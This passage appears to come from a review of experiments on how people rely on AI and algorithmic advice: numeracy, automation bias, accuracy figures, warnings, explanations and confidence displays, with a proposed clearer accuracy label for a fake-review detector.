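Dzieżyk, Hetmańczuk and Traczyk (2020), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found a link in the other direction. They ran two studies, with 100 and 181 Polish speakers, in which participants estimated the percentile ranks of real 15-year-olds on a maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than about 70% of students. For each of 30 students, participants saw five facts, including gender, family background and how often the student played online games. They decided whether to make their own estimate or use a statistical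 model's, without first seeing its prediction.

Participants knew that the model's predictions were off by about 20 percentile points on average, but they chose it for only about a third of the students. Their own estimates were off by about 23 points on average, and choosing the model reduced the error by about six points.

Participants with higher scores on the four-question Berlin Numeracy Test chose the model less often. The first study's results imply that a typical person with no right answers would choose the model for about 41% of the students, and one with four right answers for about 18%. This estimate is uncertain enough that the data are also compatible with almost no link. The second study's estimate was similar and about as uncertain. The two studies together make a real link more likely than either does alone.

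More numerate people therefore seem to have relied less on a model that was more accurate than they were. Their own estimates were no better than anyone else's, so greater skill at the task doesn't justify their choice. Dzieżyk and colleagues suggest that numerate people trusted themselves more, or that they took a risk in the hope of getting some answers almost exactly right. People who are good at maths might also feel especially qualified to judge who will do well on a maths test. The second study also measured self-rated numeracy and found no clear link between it and use of the model, which is some evidence against the idea that confidence with numbers made people avoid it.

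The two sets of results may differ because the participants had different choices to make. In the weight experiment, people saw the advice and could move part of the way towards it, but they knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy. In the maths-test studies, people had read that the model was imperfect, and they had to choose whether to hand over the whole decision before seeing its answer. Good numeracy could help a participant understand "20 points", but she would still have had to guess whether her own estimates on an unfamiliar task would miss by more.

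Neither result fits the idea that numerate people are simply better at using accuracy figures. Numeracy predicted reliance in the weight experiment even though participants had no accuracy figure to use. In the maths-test studies, which did provide one, numerate people relied less on a model they should have used more.

### An AI that diagnosed dengue too often

People could also follow a poor model because they neglect base rates. A person who keeps in mind that a disease is very rare has good reason to doubt a program that repeatedly diagnoses it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* used such a program in an experiment with 46 participants, recruited online in the United Kingdom. They decided whether fictional patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. They saw which of ten symptoms each patient had, but the researchers had chosen symptoms that didn't clearly point to one disease.

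Participants judged 60 patients with each of two AIs, before and after seeing the AI's diagnosis. One AI was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, while the other was trained mostly on dengue cases and diagnosed dengue far too often. The AIs made different kinds of mistake, but the researchers selected patients so that both were right exactly half the time.

People relied much less on the AI that favoured dengue than on the balanced AI, both when its advice was right and when it was wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced AI. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer 25% of the time, compared with 42%.

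Even so, that AI changed what people thought was likely. Its advice doubled the odds that someone would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced AI's advice. People also chose dengue more often as the trials went on, even in their first answers, before seeing the AI's diagnosis for that patient. With the balanced AI, they chose it less often over time. It seems that people can reject most of a model's recommendations and still be misled by it about how common something is.

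The researchers interpret this as the AI's bias strengthening the participants' own base-rate neglect. They concluded that participants showed little neglect at the start, because they chose dengue significantly less often than a cold. But participants still chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold, even though they had read that most people catch more than one cold a year and that Europe had reported only six locally acquired cases of dengue. If those rates applied to the patients in the study, dengue would be an extremely unlikely diagnosis for someone with vague symptoms. Participants may have neglected the base rate badly from the beginning, or they may have reasonably assumed that a company testing a diagnostic tool would include plenty of patients with each disease.

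This study doesn't show whether numerate people are better at resisting such an AI. The instructions described the base rates mostly in words, such as "very rare", so participants hardly had to calculate. They took a numeracy test at the end, but the researchers set those scores aside for a possible later study. The results are therefore averages across participants, and we can't tell from them whether the people who neglected base rates most also relied on the AI most.

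### What would a decisive test look like?

A better experiment would use both a poor model and a good one, and would show participants how accurate they are on their own. Suppose people with a little training judge about 70% of hotel reviews correctly. Each person first judges 20 reviews and learns her score. If she then follows a poor model, it can't be because she has no idea how well she would do alone.

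The researchers then randomly assign people to a model that is right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only half of each group reads the model's true accuracy. Everyone answers before and after seeing the model's prediction. A person who gets 70% right on her own should usually keep her answer when she disagrees with the 50% model and switch when she disagrees with the 90% model.

The two models would make different predictions, so people might notice that one gave less sensible answers. Comparing the groups who read no accuracy figure would help to measure this. The researchers could also follow Yin and colleagues, who built models with different true accuracies that made identical predictions on the cases participants saw. Any difference in reliance between groups shown different figures must then come from the figures.

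Participants should take an objective numeracy test, preferably a few days before the task so that it doesn't make them think harder about percentages. The test should mix easy questions with harder ones like those on the Berlin test. Participants should also take a test of general mental ability and rate their confidence in their own judgment.

The main question would be whether the link between numeracy and reliance differs between the good and poor models when people know the model's accuracy. If numeracy correlated at −.15 with switching to the poor model and .15 with switching to the good one, the researchers would need about 175 people with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The groups told the accuracy would then total about 350 people, twice as many as Suresh and colleagues tested in their whole study. Weaker correlations would require many more.

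Recording what people understood is just as important. Before they see any predictions, participants could answer four questions:

- What accuracy did you read?
- How many of the next 20 reviews will the model get right?
- How many will you get right by yourself?
- Is the model better than guessing?

Someone who reads that a model is 50% accurate and expects it to get 16 of the next 20 reviews right has probably misread the figure or doesn't believe it. But someone who expects the model to get 10 right and herself 14, yet keeps switching to its answers, has understood the figure and relies on the model anyway. If most people who follow the model do so despite understanding the figure, teaching them about percentages won't help much.

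Answering the questions could change what people do, as estimating the worst adviser's accuracy did in the game-show experiment. Researchers should therefore ask only half the participants these questions and check whether the other half behave the same way.

Measuring numeracy would show only a correlation, even with statistical controls, because these never completely remove differences in education and general ability. To find out whether numeracy improves how people rely on models, researchers would have to change it. They could randomly assign some people to a few hours of training in percentages, proportions and comparing chances, and others to equally long training in an unrelated subject. The lessons shouldn't mention AI or advice, because people might otherwise guess that the researchers wanted them to be sceptical.

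The experiment could test the effect of numeracy only if the training raised scores on a new numeracy test. If the training worked, trained people who read the accuracy figures should follow the 50% model less and the 90% model more, and answer the questions about accuracy better. If they followed both models less, the training might only have made them more confident.

Adding another group would help rule out general ability as the explanation. This group would get no accuracy figure but would see the right answer after each review, so they could learn about the model without percentages, as Jones and colleagues' students did. Skill with numbers should matter less here. If numerate people still had the same advantage in dropping the poor model, attention, memory or general ability would be a more likely explanation than their understanding of accuracy figures.

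## What else could keep people following a poor model?

People can read the numbers correctly, know how often a program is wrong, and still follow its bad advice because they never look at the evidence against it. They may also follow it because they assume that an AI knows better than they do, have no idea of the answer themselves, or find a chatbot's reasoning convincing.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a recommendation because a machine produced it, even against other evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and some gauges. They also had to press a button in response to 100 events on the map or gauges.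 Half the students had the aid, which announced these events and recommended which button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

The aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, students with the aid overlooked 2.4 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the map or gauges contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

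The students thought about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when 94% were, so overestimating the aid can't explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the map and gauges followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of .66.

Students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events and those without it to 84, so the aid was not a poor model overall. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick write in their summary that students without the aid did better, which was true of the events it missed but not of all 100 together. The joystick also needed constant attention, so leaving most of the monitoring to the aid was partly a sensible way to divide the work.

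The students might have ignored the gauges, or they might have looked at them and believed the computer instead. Skitka tested this with written scenarios that presented both sources. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated trouble in the other. They read how often each source was right (90%, 80% or 50% of the time, in every combination) and chose which engine to shut down. They mostly followed the more reliable source and had no clear preference when the two were equally reliable. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), they averaged 0.01.

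This is strong evidence against the idea that people discount other information just because a machine contradicts it. The simulator errors more likely happened because people didn't check. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and the students had nothing else to do while they compared the two percentages.

Some of the errors may also have come from a preference for acting over doing nothing, since the aid's wrong instructions were to act, often when the gauges showed no reason to. In another scenario, 61 students had to decide whether to shut down a nuclear reactor when the computer and the gauges disagreed. The averages imply that they shut it down about 68% of the time when the computer indicated a shutdown and 69% when the gauges did, so the source hardly mattered. A preference for action can't explain the hotel results, though, because calling a review fake is no more of an action than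 calling it genuine.

Telling people to check doesn't solve the problem by itself. In a second simulator experiment, with 144 students, neither an instruction to verify everything the aid said nor the word "Verify" on the screen significantly reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. Adding a second student to help monitor didn't either.

If people follow bad advice because they don't check it, those who expect to answer for their mistakes should follow less of it. The evidence is mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and fly more carefully.

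*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the 60% aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable. Each combination of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, so the result needs repeating. If further studies confirm it, it would be hard to explain by numeracy, because making people accountable doesn't teach them about percentages.

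### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) argues that merely knowing that advice comes from an AI makes people rely on it too much. Participants played a trust game for money, according to *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), which used a simplified version of the game. In the usual form, one player decides how much money to give another, the amount is increased, and the second player decides how much to return. Participants followed the AI's advice even when it contradicted both the information they had and their own assessment. This often left them worse off and harmed other people.

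If the AI label is responsible, the same advice should have less influence when it seems to come from a person. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 295 people, who judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction attributed to either humans or an AI. Participants didn't know that the predictions were right exactly half the time.

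People agreed with the predictions on 48.4 of the 80 faces when the predictions were labeled as coming from an AI and on 46.9 when they were labeled as coming from a human, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who ignored the predictions would have agreed with 40 on average, so neither label made people follow them much. The results are still compatible with a difference between the labels of up to about three faces, which would be large given that the predictions raised agreement by only seven or eight.

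Participants in Pearson and colleagues' experiment agreed with about 30 of the 40 right predictions but only 17 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues say this shows that participants used the guidance strategically, but people who ignored the predictions would show a similar gap. In earlier research, people judged 67% of such faces correctly without help, so someone giving only her own answers would agree with about 27 of the right predictions and 13 of the wrong ones. Participants in the new experiment were right 66% of the time, so the guidance made almost no difference to their accuracy.

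Among people who saw the AI label, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. This link wasn't significant among those who saw the human label. The label may therefore matter for people who already like AI, although a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ.

Other experiments, such as Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing study, have found a preference for AI advice. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students estimated how much of a news article a human had written. They relied more on both ChatGPT and linguistic experts than on other students. A language model might well be better than a student at recognising machine-written text, so the preference for ChatGPT could be a reasonable guess about which source is more accurate.

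People don't always trust an algorithm, and when they do, they can lose that trust quickly. *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice* describes an experiment in which people played rock–paper–scissors with an algorithm's help. They often used its advice too little, especially after it had made early errors.

### Questions that people can't answer alone

People are more likely to follow a poor model when they think they would do even worse alone. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) summarises several studies in which people relied more on an AI when a decision seemed hard. In one of these, *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), people relied more on a model for cases unlike those it had learned from, because they thought their own performance was worse on those cases.

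Following a model because a case is unfamiliar can be a mistake, since models also tend to do worse on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a person is right on 75% of familiar cases and a model on 85%. If her accuracy falls to 55% on unfamiliar cases and the model's falls to 65%, she should still follow it. But if hers falls only to 70% while the model's falls to 65%, she should stop following it. She can notice that a case feels strange to her, but she can't judge from that feeling how much less reliable the model is on it.

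People may also think better of a poor model if its mistakes come on hard decisions, perhaps because they excuse errors they could have made themselves. According to Zhang and colleagues, Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought an AI was more accurate when it made mistakes on hard decisions than on easy ones.

However, people don't always rely on a model more when a task is harder. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Cao and Huang in which people spent longer looking at an AI's recommendations on harder tasks but did not agree with them more. People can also rely on a model too little when a question is hard, as the students in Liang and colleagues' study did with the hard images.

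### Judging a model by how often it agrees

People who know nothing about a model's accuracy can compare its answers with their own on cases where they feel sure. Lu and Yin (2021) tested this in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, using predictions about whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They first ran a pilot study with 315 people to find cases on which people felt confident and mostly agreed. The main experiment began with 20 of these cases, and the model gave the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the participant's group. All participants then did the same ten further cases, on which the researchers measured how much they relied on the model.

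Participants never learned any right answers. The more often the model had agreed with them on the first 20 cases, the more they relied on it afterwards.

Judging a model by how often it agrees with one's confident answers is reasonable if those answers are usually right. Suppose someone is right on 90% of the cases she feels sure about, and her errors are unrelated to the model's. She will agree with an 80% accurate model on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of these cases, but with a 50% accurate model on only 50%. The method fails when the model has the same biases as she does, because she will then agree with its mistakes and count them as successes.

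Judging an assistant by how often it agrees with one's own answers could also explain why students who saw no corrections in Jones and colleagues' second experiment followed an always-wrong assistant about as often as an always-right one. Half of the students' confident earlier answers were wrong, so each assistant contradicted them twice, and the two would have seemed equally good to students who judged by agreement.

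In Lu and Yin's second experiment, participants learned after the first 20 cases that the model had got either 50% or 80% of them right. Their reliance then depended mostly on this figure, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer mattered. So people judge a model's accuracy by how often it agrees with them when they have nothing better, and they can stop doing so when they're given an accuracy figure. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that laypeople generally can't use such a figure.

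A third experiment found that people don't always rely less on a model after confidently disagreeing with it. Such disagreements reduced reliance among people who otherwise agreed with the model mostly on cases they felt sure about, but had no effect on those who agreed with it mostly on cases they were unsure about.

### Fluent answers and the effort of checking

Chatbots add material to their answers, which can make a wrong answer look better supported. Jones and colleagues' assistant was more persuasive when it conversed with people than when it gave a one-line hint, and highlighting random words made people more likely to agree with Lai and Tan's program.

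Detail can also help people spot an error if they know enough to recognize it. Zhang and colleagues had 200 people read short biographies and pick each person's profession from five options, with help from an AI that was wrong on five of the 19 biographies. About half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's prediction. The highlighting made people less likely to accept wrong predictions on easy biographies. It didn't help on hard ones, and on the hardest it may have made people more likely to accept a wrong prediction.

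Easy access to other sources should make fluent mistakes less of a problem. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested this by giving 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the wrong one was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which sounds plausible if one overlooks the word "single". Participants could use any other website or AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

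People continued to accept wrong answers although they could check them. Some participants always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on their existing views, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on the answer itself. Those who consulted another AI tended to get more answers right, but those who used ordinary web search did not. These are correlations, because participants chose whether and where to check.

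The researchers assigned the chatbot's style at random, and participants agreed more with a warm chatbot's wrong answers than with a neutral one's. A warm style isn't evidence that an answer is right. But according to Yazan and colleagues, earlier research on warmth is mixed, and one study found that warmth didn't make people more willing to accept chatbots.

They also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions and could look things up. Those who searched the web followed the AI less blindly and got more answers right, but people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it. Skipping the check does no harm when the chatbot is right, though. Kaiser and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for a search task visited fewer websites than people who used Google, with no loss in performance.

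Checking a model's output takes time, and many experiments give people little reason to do it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that the usual incentives encourage people to rely too much on AI. In its experiment with 180 people, a different incentive scheme significantly reduced over-reliance. Changing the incentives might not have helped much if the only problem had been that people misunderstood how good the AI was.

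### Which explanations still work when people know the accuracy is low?

The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Reason for following the model | Accuracy unknown | Accuracy known to be low |
|---|---|---|
| People don't check other evidence | They follow it, especially when busy | They may still follow it if checking takes effort |
| They expect an AI to be accurate | They follow it | They follow it much less |
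| It agrees with their confident answers | They follow it | Agreement matters little |
| They doubt their own answer | They follow it on hard questions | They still follow it if they expect to do no better alone |
| Its answers are fluent and detailed | They follow it | They trust it less in general, but a good argument may still persuade them |
| Following it saves effort | They follow it | They still follow it if mistakes cost them little |

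The AI label and a model's agreement with answers people feel confident about are weak explanations for why people keep relying on a model after learning that it is poor. People in the game-show experiment switched to the worst adviser's answers less often when they knew its score, and Lu and Yin's participants stopped using agreement as a guide when they learned the model's accuracy.

Doubt about one's own answer fits the evidence better. Jones and colleagues' discredited assistant persuaded far more of the unsure students than of those who were sure and correct. Doubt and the wish to save effort could also explain why the hotel workers followed a program they believed was 50% accurate. But neither explains why they followed it more often than workers who had read no accuracy figure. Misreading the 50% could still explain that difference.

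## What helps people rely less on a poor model?

It matters whether an intervention changes how well people understand a model's accuracy, how willing they are to follow it in general, or how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Clearer numbers can help only the people who misread the old ones. A warning can make people follow a model less without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

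### Why following a model less isn't always better

Suppose a person is right on 75% of two-option questions, and her errors are unrelated to the model's. When she and the model disagree, she switches to its answer 40% of the time, whether or not it is right. The table shows her accuracy with three models and what would happen if she changed her behaviour.

| What she does when they disagree | 60% model | 75% model | 90% model |
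|---|---|---|---|
| Switches 40% of the time | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Switches 20% of the time | 72% | 75% | 78% |
| Always goes with whichever of them is more accurate overall | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Switches 40% of the time when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong | 75% | 78.8% | 82.5% |

A warning that halves how often she switches to the model's answer raises her accuracy by three percentage points with the 60% model and lowers it by three with the 90% model. This is a problem for general warnings, because companies put them on both good and poor models.

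Understanding both accuracy figures is more useful, because she would then ignore the 60% model and always follow the 90% one. But her accuracy still can't exceed the higher of the two figures, so she gains nothing when they are equal. Spotting more of the model's mistakes, as in the last row, improves her accuracy with all three models.

In earlier experiments, remedies such as feedback, payment for accuracy and analogies mostly changed people's general willingness to follow a model, if they changed reliance at all.

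### Stating how often the model is wrong

The simplest change to an accuracy figure is to restate it as an error rate. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tried this with 175 university students who imagined they were doctors diagnosing a made-up disease. The diagnosis depended on whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. The students judged 60 samples with an AI's recommendations and then 25 more without them. The AI got ten of the 60 wrong, all of them samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

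Before the students started, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The true error rate was 17%, which the researchers rounded up. The table shows how often students misjudged the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| What students read | With the AI | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
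| 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

In Vicente and Matute's study, students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer of these mistakes than students who read no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but the "80% correct" group didn't differ significantly from either of the others, so the gap between 13% and 20% could be due to chance. The overall effect was small (partial eta squared = .043), with the wording accounting for about 4% of the variation not explained by other factors. Vicente and Matute also describe experiments by Kim and Song, in which either figure made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations and the two worked equally well.

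The students who read an error rate don't seem to have understood the AI better. At the end, all the students estimated how often it had been wrong. The group given no figure came closest, with an average estimate of 22%, although it had followed the AI's mistakes most often. The "20% wrong" group estimated 27% and the "80% correct" group 35%. Estimates varied much more in the "80% correct" group than in the others, perhaps because some students mistakenly gave the share of recommendations that were right.

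Caution did not lower these students' accuracy on the other samples. All three groups did about equally well on them because the students could see the answers for themselves. On a task where people need the model's help, the same caution could lead to fewer right answers.

### General warnings

In a second experiment, 198 people recruited online read that AI could help reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased or make mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people who read this warning misjudged 17% of the samples, while those who didn't misjudged 30%. The warning accounted for about 4% of the remaining variation.

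The same warning had a much smaller effect in a third experiment, with 243 people. Those who read it misjudged 32% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 35% for those who didn't, and the difference was not significant. The average reduction across the two experiments is about eight percentage points, but the results differ so much that it is hard to predict how well such a warning would work.

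The third experiment also included people who worked without the AI. They were right on about 97% of all samples and misjudged only 4% of those the AI would have got wrong. For them, an AI that was right 83% of the time would have been a poor model. The AI did help people with one kind of sample that those working alone found harder, but those who had it were right on about 94% of samples overall.

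More than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes. They estimated its error rate at about 20%, which was roughly right, but still accepted about a third of its mistakes. A general warning added little to what they already knew.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning at least kept people from repeating the AI's mistakes after the AI was turned off. At that point, people who had read the warning misjudged 15% of the relevant samples, compared with 24% for people who had used the AI without the warning and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never used the AI. However, testing whether the warning worked requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups, and the difference between them was not significant.

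### Warnings about particular risks

A more detailed warning might do better than a single sentence. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 American adults, using health questions to chatbots as its example. A comparison group saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. Everyone else first read a set of cards, each explaining one risk and giving an example of a chatbot conversation that had gone wrong. The risks concerned either chatbots in general or their use for health, and some people also read how chatbots produce their answers.

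The cards lowered people's trust in chatbots for health information from 3.1 to 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, a moderate effect of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than cards about general risks. Explaining how chatbots work had a smaller effect that wasn't significant.

But the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.9 with the cards and 4.0 without. In written comments, many people said they would be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

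The cards' effects varied with people's AI literacy, or knowledge of how AI works, which Zhou and colleagues measured with two test questions. In the comparison group, those who knew least about chatbots trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards reduced trust most among people with low AI literacy and raised confidence only among people with high AI literacy. People who don't much enjoy effortful thought, which psychologists call having a low need for cognition, became less confident after reading the cards.

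These three results came from at least ten exploratory comparisons. Only the link between AI literacy and confidence would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Lower confidence may also be an improvement for some people, such as those who know little about chatbots but feel certain about when to trust them.

The experiment can't show whether the doubt was useful, because nobody had to accept or reject a particular answer. People rated their trust soon after reading a series of cards about risks, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. They could have gone on to reject good advice along with bad, though one result hints that they became more selective. The cards reduced people's preference for chatbots over web search by about 0.3 standard deviations for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but had no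 clear effect when people wanted company.

### Showing more of the model's reasoning

One idea for helping people spot a model's mistakes is to show them how it reached its answer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 adults in Germany and Austria judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an overall verdict from an AI that judged 75% of the cars correctly. The participants were split into four groups of 60. One group saw only the overall verdict, and another also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on details such as mileage. A third group saw the overall verdict with a short written explanation, and the fourth saw all of this.

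| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall verdict and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Accuracy rose because people followed the AI more and the AI was usually right, not because they got better at noticing when it was wrong. The separate verdicts made people follow about five percentage points more of the right advice and reject about six points less of the wrong advice. Their net effect on accuracy, about two points, wasn't significant. Explanations raised the odds of a right decision by 16%, which was barely significant on the researchers' planned one-sided test, but they too seem to have worked by making people follow the AI more.

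With a poor enough model, the fullest display would make people less accurate. If the AI were right only 40% of the time and people still followed and rejected its advice at the same rates, the display would lower their accuracy from about 53% to 52%. It would help only if the AI were right more than about 47% of the time.

The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the two agreed. People who could see this agreement followed more of the right advice (80%, compared with 71% for those who couldn't) but rejected less of the wrong advice (25%, compared with 38%). They apparently took agreement as confirmation. Yet Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not. Participants couldn't find this out because they never learned the right answers. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, which could easily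 make the same mistake twice, though agreement may be a good sign in some real systems.

Seeing the two verdicts made almost no difference when they disagreed. People could have treated the disagreement as a reason to look at the car more closely, but nothing on the screen explained what it meant.

Encouragement to follow the AI would have helped these participants more than a warning. They overrode 30.5% of its verdicts, although about two-thirds of those verdicts were right. Anyone who followed the AI every time would have judged 75% of the cars correctly, eight percentage points more than the best group.

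### Telling people where the model is weak

An overall accuracy figure is the same for every answer, so it can't help people decide which ones to reject. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues tested figures that varied from case to case. Their 272 American participants read about people in California, including their education and working hours, and judged whether each earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 for money and learned the right answer after each one.

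One group worked alone. The other four saw the predictions of an AI that was right on 32 of the 40 cases. One saw only these predictions, one also knew that the AI was 80% accurate, and one also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. The last group saw both the overall 80% and the AI's accuracy on people similar to the one in each case. To produce this second figure, the researchers trained another program on the AI's mistakes to sort people into groups that were easy or hard for the AI to predict.

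People working alone got 78.0% of the cases right. Those who saw only the AI's predictions got 79.0%, and those who also saw its overall accuracy got 79.6%. Neither group did significantly better than people working alone. But people who saw the AI's confidence got 82.5% right, and those who saw its accuracy on similar people got 81.5%, both significantly more than people working alone. These two groups also did slightly better than the AI, which they couldn't have done just by following its predictions more often.

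Four of the AI's eight mistakes came with a suitably low confidence figure, and the other four with a misleadingly high one. The table compares the odds of following the AI with the odds among people who saw only its predictions. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| Extra information | AI right | AI wrong, case figure low | AI wrong, case figure high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
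| Confidence in each prediction | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.2 | 0.5–0.6 | 1.9 |

People shown the overall figure tended to follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong predictions weren't significant. Low case-by-case figures led people to follow less wrong advice, but wrongly high ones led them to follow more, so the total stayed about the same. People shown the case-by-case figures did better because they followed more of the right advice.

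How much such figures would help in practice depends on what share of a model's mistakes are made with confidence. Behzad and colleagues set that share themselves, at half. Their second program was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the AI would be right, on a set of cases where guessing would have been 50% accurate. The researchers suggest that accuracy on similar people helped slightly more than confidence did, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they handled wrong predictions, and the confidence group had the higher score.

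### Choosing a better model

People can sometimes avoid a poor model by picking a different one. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 decisions about skin cancer photographs, loan applications and hotel reviews. People could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. The researchers assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own.

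Some people chose a system without seeing how accurate it was, while others saw an accuracy figure of about 65% or 90% for each one. All the good systems had the high figure, so a low figure always meant a bad system. But a third of the bad systems also had the high figure, because they were supposed to have done well in tests despite learning from poor data.

People who saw the figures earned more. The increase was equivalent to about 1.2 extra right answers out of ten when three systems were bad, 0.8 when six were, and 0.3 when nine were, though the last increase wasn't significant. People with the figures handed over about as many decisions as people without them but chose bad systems less often, so the figures improved their choices without discouraging them from taking good advice.

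Percentages are also easier to use for choosing between systems than for deciding whether to trust a single system. To choose, people only had to notice which figure was higher. Taking the figures literally would have misled them, because a system with a 65% figure was right only 15% of the time.

People didn't learn from the figures when to avoid every system. When nine of the systems were bad, even someone who chose only from those with a high figure would have picked a good one only a quarter of the time, and been right on about 34% of the decisions she handed over. She would probably have done better deciding alone. Yet people in these groups handed over about a third of their decisions.

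Another 30 people chose among nine bad systems and one good one, but they also saw the quality of the data each system was trained on, which let them identify the good one with certainty. They got about three more answers right out of ten than people who chose without this information. They avoided the bad systems but handed only 57.7% of their decisions to the good one, so they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have.

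### Rewriting "60% accurate"

Suppose a travel website offers a program that detects fake reviews, with a label that reads "60% accurate". The website has also found that people judge 75% of the same reviews correctly without help. A better label might read:

> Out of 100 hotel reviews, half of them fake, this program judges 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. People without the program judge 75 correctly. If you disagree with the program, your own answer is more likely to be right.

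Researchers have tested some parts of this label, but not the whole.

| Part of the label | Evidence from experiments on models |
|---|---|
| Counts out of a stated total | Adding "5 out of 10 times" to a 50% figure reduced agreement with Lai and Tan's program |
| The number of mistakes | It helped Vicente and Matute's students more than no figure did, but not clearly more than the accuracy |
| A comparison with people | Yin and colleagues showed workers their own score beside the model's, but showed it to everyone, so its separate effect is unknown |
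| A bottom-line meaning | It slightly improved judgments about how links had spread on social media, but the experiment couldn't test it on a system that was wrong |

The advice in the last sentence depends on how the program compares with people working without help. If those people judged only 51 of the 100 reviews correctly, as in Lai and Tan's experiment, the sentence should instead advise anyone who is unsure to go with the program. The original label, "60% accurate", would be the same in both cases. The advice also has to suit the reader, because someone much worse than average at spotting fakes might do well to follow a program that most people should ignore.

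Even the improved label is the same for every review. The website could add that the program gets 80 out of 100 long reviews right but only 40 out of 100 short ones. Someone who gets 75% of each kind right could then follow the program on long reviews and ignore it on short ones. If the two kinds were equally common, she would be right 77.5% of the time, more often than she or the program would be alone. Behzad and colleagues tested figures of this sort only with a fairly good model, and people followed it more when the figures were misleadingly high. The website would therefore need to check both figures on new reviews before publishing them.
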